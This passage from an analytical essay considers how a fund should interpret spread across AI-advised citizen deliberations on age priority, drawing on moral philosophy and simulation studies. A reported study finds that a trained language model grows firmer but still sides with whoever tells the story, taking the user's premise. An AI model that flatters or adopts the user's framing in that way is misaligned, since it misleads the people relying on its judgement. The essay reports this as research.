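It therefore seems best to keep all twenty-four groups in the main analysis and report the screened result beside it. If the screen rejected four of D's groups and none of A's, the remaining groups would no longer be a fair comparison, and adviser D might have caused the rejections. Screeners should not see the ratings or the advisers' names, although a transcript will often reveal both.

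### Firmer answers that are not better

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026) gives a reason not to trust an adviser just because its results are the most consistent, even if the fund can't check its conclusion against a known answer. The researchers trained a small language model, a version of Gemma 4, to argue well about moral dilemmas from four classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism, then judged which was better in every pair, comparing each pair in both orders. The training rewarded the arguments that won.

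| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much firmer, using more words like "must" and "should", but its judgement did not improve on any of the last three measures. It was still almost as likely as before to side with whoever told the story, even when that was the other party. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplied.

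The researchers tested one small model and trained each version only once. Choosing the right moral for a fable is also a narrow test of moral judgement. But the result is enough to show that the fund could not rely on the link it assumes. An adviser like this one could make its groups' ratings agree closely, whatever the order of arguments, while passing on any slant in the briefing. If such advisers halved the standard deviation within each adviser's groups to 5, the same four averages would give an F ratio of 16.8 instead of 4.2, even if the deliberation had not improved.

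### Objections to the design

A stable conclusion may reflect only a bias that all the advisers share. When all nine judges in Kohli's results agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Similarly, both facilitators in the charity experiment lowered donations to the Global Fund for Women, so comparing them with each other would have shown a gap of only 1.7 points. The 5.5-point shift was visible because some discussions had no facilitator.

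The fund should therefore add groups without an adviser. Six such groups would be enough to detect a shared shift of roughly 9 points or more. It could also include an adviser instructed to argue from an unpopular moral theory, which would be less likely to lean the same way as the others. Neither addition would reveal a bias that the citizens and advisers share, and there may be several such biases because models learn from human writing.

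Conversely, a conclusion may change with the adviser for a good reason. Perhaps adviser D's groups averaged 71 because D raised an argument that the others missed. Models do seem to differ in this respect. In *MOREBENCH*, they met between 32% and 69% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, though some of that gap may arise because companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning.

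The fund could test this by adding any argument that only D made to the briefing, without naming D, and running new groups with adviser A. If their average rose from 52 to nearly 71, the argument would account for most of the difference. If it stayed near 52, something else about D would be responsible, such as its persistence or tone. A rise would not prove that the argument is sound, but the fund could then publish it for others to criticize.

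The objection about the organisers is harder to answer because they choose the question, the briefing and the advisers, and the result depends on all three. If they had left out adviser D, the variance of the other three averages would have been 9, below the 16.7 expected from noise. The estimated adviser effect would then have been zero, and nothing in the published data would have looked wrong. Parisi and colleagues also warn that facilitators may come to serve the organisers more than the group.

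Preregistration doesn't solve this, because organisers can preregister a convenient list of advisers. They could instead pick advisers at random from all those available to the public, and let critics of the fund write one of the framings. It would help even more if a second organisation ran its own version with different wording and advisers. This would vary the organiser too, but it would require another twenty-four groups.

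## Whether spread across runs shows indeterminacy or process noise

Once the fund has its twenty-four ratings, it must decide what they mean. The ratings might cluster around 59, or ten groups might end near 30 and fourteen near 80. The average is about 59 either way, but in the split case no group gave a rating close to it. Neither a single cluster nor a split is enough to tell whether the question has an answer, because different causes can produce the same pattern.

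### Five explanations

- *Process noise.* Who spoke first, or something equally irrelevant, pushed the groups apart.
- *Missing information.* Some groups misread the survival figures, or never heard that poorer people tend to die younger.
- *Different starting values.* Each citizen has a determinate answer, the one she would reach after enough reflection, but the answers differ because some citizens care most about years of life and others about a fair span.
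- *Options that are incomparable or on a par.* The reasons for a strong priority and a weak one don't rank either above the other.
- *Moral indeterminacy.* The question has no single correct answer, perhaps because a concept it relies on is vague.

The phrase "on a par" comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a citizen can't say which of two priority rules is better. If the rules were equal, a small improvement to one, such as free parking for patients, should make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, the rules were probably not equal. They could be on a par, or they could be incomparable, meaning that no comparison holds between them. The test isn't decisive, because someone who thinks one rule is much better but doesn't know which would also ignore the parking.

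Russ Shafer-Landau argued in 1994 that people who believe in objective moral truths can accept that some moral questions have no determinate answer. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. Similarly, a 20-year-old clearly hasn't had a fair span of life and a 90-year-old clearly has, but there may be no fact of the matter about a 65-year-old. Options on a par also leave a question without a single correct answer, so they are strictly a form of moral indeterminacy. They are listed separately because a question can have precise terms and still offer two options that the reasons don't rank.

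A moral realist can therefore accept that the fund's question is indeterminate without giving up realism. In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, Enoch describes his own strong form of realism as "an existential, not a universal, thesis". On this view, objective moral truths exist, but they need not settle every moral question.

### The argument from spread to indeterminacy

Someone who thinks that the split reveals indeterminacy might argue as follows:

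1. If a question has a determinate answer, good enough deliberation would reach it.
2. These runs were good enough.
3. They reached different conclusions.
4. So the question has no determinate answer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because if every run had reached the answer, they would all have agreed. A critic must therefore deny either that good deliberation would find the answer or that these runs were good deliberation.

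A realist can say that the truth may be out of reach. There was some exact number of people in Rome on the day Caesar died, but careful historians could disagree about it forever. If moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, careful deliberators might miss them too.

This objection lets a realist explain disagreement by assuming that groups are bad at finding the right answer, but then a single panel's conclusion is little better than a coin toss. Suppose the fund asks a yes-or-no question instead, and the groups split twelve to twelve. If there is a right answer and each group independently has a 70% chance of finding it, the probability of an even split is about 2%. If there is no right answer and each group is as likely to say yes as no, the probability is about 16%, eight times as high. But if there is a right answer and each group has only a 55% chance of finding it, the probability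 is about 14%, so an even split is hardly evidence of indeterminacy.

On the subjectivist view that a person's right answer is whatever she would favour after ideal reflection, the premise about good deliberation is true by definition, but only for one person at a time. Different conclusions from different people might show only that the people differ. To establish indeterminacy, the fund would need to find one citizen who could reach either conclusion through equally good deliberation. Its groups contain different citizens, and if it had the same citizens deliberate again, carryover from the first deliberation would prevent a fresh start.

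The practical objection is that a weekend of deliberation is too short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a moral disagreement *radical* if it would persist in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for. Realists doubt that many disagreements are radical, and blame self-interest, prejudice, false beliefs about the facts or too little systematic reflection. Derek Parfit added that people have pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on convergence.

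The evidence for radical disagreement is disputed. Psychologists have traced higher rates of some kinds of violence among white people in the American South to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses to small insults. John Doris and other philosophers argue that this moral difference between South and North might well survive ideal conditions, because no mistake about the facts seems to explain it. They call their argument tentative, and critics can reply that neither Southerners nor Northerners have tested their views by careful reflection.

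The practical objection is fair, but no evidence could count against it if every disagreement is treated as proof of poor reflection. There is also no agreed standard for good reflection. According to *Moral Disagreement*, descriptions of the proper method are so vague that it may be hard to tell whether anyone has applied it competently. The fund could set its own standard in advance and judge each run against it without looking at the ratings. If runs that met the standard still disagreed, the fund could conclude that a weekend of careful reflection doesn't reliably lead to one answer. That is a weaker conclusion than indeterminacy, but it may be all the fund needs to know before it changes its rules.

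### Who decides which reflection counts?

The fund might also face several reasonable standards that favour different answers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this problem in "On the Limits of Idealized Values", an essay on the same form of subjectivism. On this view, the result of reflection is what makes an answer right, so nobody can judge a way of reflecting by whether it finds the right answer. Some ways of changing a person's values, such as a blow to the head, clearly shouldn't count, but others are harder to classify. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and an insight afterwards.

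He considers three ways to choose a procedure and finds problems with each:

- Choose one that is best whatever the person thinks, such as giving her all the facts. But facts alone won't tell her how to settle conflicts between her values, and the order in which she learns them may matter, as it does in full-information theories.
- Choose the procedure she favours now. But she may be torn between several, and this leaves no room for her to be wrong about which is best.
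- Choose the procedure her idealised self would favour. This is circular, and too many procedures pass the test. Someone whom brainwashing had turned into a devotee of paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith allows that different procedures might converge, or at least rule out some of the same things. For example, he doubts that any plausible ideal version of himself would devote his resources to eating bricks. Where the procedures disagree, he thinks people must choose for themselves which to follow, and that this choice partly creates their values instead of discovering them.

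Suppose the fund tells some groups to look for the simplest principle and others to keep their firmest judgements about particular patients. The first groups end near 80 and the second near 30. Both could have followed their instructions perfectly, so the choice of standard for good deliberation would determine the answer. A realist can reply that the better standard is the one that tracks the moral facts, but would still need a way to tell which standard does.

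### Simulated reasoners who still diverge

Computer models can show how often different starting points lead to the same conclusion when every reasoner follows the same rules. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used a formal model from Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. A simulated agent starts with some *commitments*, which are sentences it accepts. It then adjusts a theory and its commitments in turn to raise a score:

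*Z* = 0.55*A* + 0.35*S* + 0.10*F*

*A* measures how well the theory accounts for the current commitments, *S* how much the theory implies from few principles, and *F* how close the commitments remain to the original ones. In one example, an agent first accepts that a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but that a judge may not frame an innocent person to save five hostages. The agent then adopts the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone, and gives up its view about the trolley.

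For the main comparison, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each about seven sentences, and gave each set two random starting points, keeping the weights the same. The table covers only the 13,621 of 26,000 agents that reached the strictest kind of equilibrium, which requires the highest possible score and a theory that accounts for all the agent's commitments and implies nothing else.

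| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points that led to only one equilibrium | 10,440 of 13,621 | 77% |
| Pairs of starting points that led to the same equilibrium | 648 of 2,444 | 27% |
| Pairs with compatible commitments at the start | 517 of 7,368 | 7% |
| Pairs with compatible commitments at the end | 2,260 of 7,368 | 31% |

The row on shared equilibria includes only pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one equilibrium. Two sets of commitments are compatible if they don't contradict each other given the arguments, so they can be compatible even when one agent accepts a sentence on which the other has no view.

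Reflection made the agents more compatible, but most pairs still ended with different positions, mainly because they started with different commitments. Both agents in a pair had the same arguments, so missing information can't explain the difference. For 23% of successful starting points, the model could reach more than one equilibrium because several adjustments were sometimes equally good and it picked one at random. This is like a group choosing between two equally defensible answers by taking whichever it hears first.

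Freivogel also tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 sets of arguments. A median of 870 starting points reached a full equilibrium, but these led to a median of only 22 different equilibria. Two clusters among the fund's groups would therefore not be surprising, even if no group had made a mistake. Yet in every set of arguments, each sentence appeared in one equilibrium and its negation in another, so the few equilibria could still conflict on any point.

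The percentages are not estimates for real people, who consider far more than seven sentences and, unlike Freivogel's agents, can talk to each other. Other models may be less encouraging. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found it surprisingly hard for a simulated community to converge on a few equilibria, even though each member was certain to reach an equilibrium. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a report on variants of Freivogel's model, says that the right variant depends on the context in which researchers use it.

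### Does agreement show that an answer is right?

Agreement across runs doesn't prove that the shared answer is true. In Freivogel's simulations, the sentences had no content, so there was no moral truth for the agents to find, but their positions still became more compatible. He attributes this largely to the agents' preference for systematic theories, and giving that preference more weight in extra simulations produced more compatibility. People who share a taste for simple principles might converge for the same reason. They might also converge because they share a prejudice or use advisers who lean the same way.

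The single cluster around 59 could even hide a deep disagreement. Suppose 58% of citizens would answer 80 and the other 42% would answer 30. If each group averages its members' views, the groups' ratings will average 59 with a standard deviation of about 7, although nobody thinks 59 is right. If each group adopts its majority's view instead, about seventeen groups will answer 80 and seven will answer 30.

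Agreement is better evidence when it holds despite differences that would be expected to produce disagreement. If groups with different starting values, advisers and orders of argument all privately accepted 59 and could answer the main objections to it, a realist would have some reason to think it was close to the truth. A subjectivist would conclude only that these people reach the same answer on reflection.

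### What each explanation predicts

Four changes to the study could help the fund separate the explanations. The predictions in the table assume that one explanation is the main cause of the spread.

| Main cause | Longer runs | Shared information | Different irrelevant features | Groups examine each other's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process noise | Spread shrinks, unless early steps have locked in | Little change | Ratings move | Groups find steps they can't defend and revise them |
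| Missing information | Spread shrinks if groups can find the facts themselves | Spread shrinks | Little change | One group accepts the other's correction |
| Different starting values | Spread stays or grows | Little change | Little change | Each group follows the other's reasoning but rejects its starting point |
| Options incomparable or on a par | Spread stays | Little change | Ratings may move | Groups accept both answers as reasonable, and a small improvement to one settles nothing |
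| Moral indeterminacy from a vague concept | Spread stays on borderline cases | Little change | Ratings may move on borderline cases | Groups agree on clear cases and find no mistake in each other's treatment of borderline ones |

Sharing information gives the cleanest test, because only missing information predicts a large effect. It is also worth doing for its own sake.

Changing irrelevant features doesn't reliably separate process noise from indeterminacy. If reversing the order of two arguments moves a group from 30 to 80, the order has clearly caused some spread. But if the reasons favour neither answer, something else has to decide between them, and that might well be the order. Noise and indeterminacy can therefore both be present. Finding no irrelevant feature that shifts the answers doesn't rule out noise either, because an effect that depends on a combination of features may go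 unnoticed, as in the studies of data analysis.

Longer runs are also hard to interpret. With more time, groups might correct their mistakes, or they might move further apart because their values differ. A commenter in the forum discussion *CEV* claims that the further we extrapolate people's wishes, the harder it is to make them cohere. A group that reached its principle in the first hour might also spend the extra time defending it.

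Before groups examine each other's routes, the fund should remove the ratings from the transcripts to reduce herding. It should then ask each group which step of the other's reasoning it would refuse to take, and why. An objection like "You used the wrong survival figure" points to missing information, while "We don't think people who have paid in for decades deserve extra" points to different values. Asking which route was better would probably not help, because each group is likely to approve of whatever led to its own answer, as Carlsmith's paperclip example suggests.

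### Three ways to get fourteen groups at 80 and ten at 30

At least three explanations predict the same split:

- *Indeterminacy.* The arguments permit both answers, and minor influences lead 58% of groups to 80.
- *Differing values.* Slightly more citizens favour 80 than 30 (53% against 47%), and each group follows its majority. If ties can go either way, about 58% of random groups of twelve will end at 80.
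- *Early lock-in.* Of all the citizens, 58% lean towards 80, and each group follows its first speaker.

We would expect fourteen groups at 80 and ten at 30 under any of the three explanations, and each can also account for stable clusters. If the question is indeterminate, a group never hears a decisive reason to leave its position. If the groups have different values, each group's members still care about the same things as before. If a group locked in early, its members have built their principles around the opening claim, so new arguments seem to confirm it.

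The fund's private ratings from before the weekend could help distinguish the last two explanations. A group's rating would match its first speaker's initial view in all twenty-four groups if first speakers determined the results, but in only about fifteen if majorities did. The fund should choose the first speakers at random, because people who volunteer to speak first may also be more persuasive.

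Even if every group's answer matched its first speaker's, indeterminacy would remain possible, because an opening remark can settle a question that the arguments leave open. The fund would learn more by showing each group the other cluster's reasoning. If the groups at 30 abandoned their position after seeing a line of reasoning they had never considered, early lock-in would be the better explanation. If they accepted both positions as reasonable, indeterminacy would become more plausible. A match with majorities would suggest that the citizens' values differ, but it wouldn't show that each citizen has a determinate answer, since some might have reached a different one after an equally good weekend with different people.

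### Spread, muddle and waiting

One proposal for acting on uncertain values comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He suggests that a very powerful AI should look for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and act where those wishes agree. He separates two problems:

- *Spread*, in his sense, means that the AI can't predict what someone would want, whether because of chance, unknown facts or the difficulty of the calculation. For instance, someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
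- *Muddle* means that someone's wishes contradict themselves. She wouldn't want the banana if she got it, but she would complain if she didn't.

The fund's groups could be muddled even if their ratings showed no spread. All twenty-four might settle on 59, then object that the fund was neglecting the young if it adopted 59 and wronging the old if it didn't. The fund could check for this by asking each group to imagine living under several rules and say which they would protest against.

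Where humanity's future course shows significant spread, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle together become too great, a young AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down safely. Both problems should also weaken the case for making something happen faster than the case for preventing it. (Later in the essay he doubts that detailed rules about influence belong in the AI's initial design.)

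His category of spread combines process noise with missing information, which makes sense for a machine that waits in either case. The fund has more reason to separate the two, because it can correct a misread survival figure in an afternoon. It also can't suspend itself, because patients arrive every week and keeping the existing rule is a decision about who goes first.

### What the fund can do before it knows the cause

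The fund can act on whatever the two clusters have in common. If groups at 30 and at 80 would all treat a 20-year-old before an 85-year-old with the same prospects, the fund can adopt that rule now and leave closer cases as they are. It should confirm that the groups agree by asking them about specific patients.

It should be wary of adopting the average, 59, as the answer. The average is a sensible estimate if each rating is the same correct answer plus random error. If the citizens have different values, 59 is a compromise they might accept as fair, but the study hasn't shown that it is right. If 30 and 80 are on a par, each may belong to a coherent policy, while a rating of 59 is consistent with neither. There may be no sensible midpoint, for example, between a rule that uses age only to break ties and a rule that guarantees everyone a fair span of life.

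If the fund must choose between the clusters, it could present both sets of reasons to its members, let them vote, and try the winning rule for a year. A trial is easier to reverse than closing a ward. The fund should also say openly that members chose the rule by vote, since the deliberations did not lead to a single answer.

More reflection can be risky. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that people with firm convictions can lose something they care about if they defer to a process whose result is partly arbitrary. The objection answers the argument that deferring does no harm, because either everyone's reflection converges on an answer worth having, or it doesn't and every outcome is equally good. A citizen who is already sure that the fund must keep its promises to long-standing members, for example, risks being talked out of that conviction by spending another weekend with a persuasive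 adviser.
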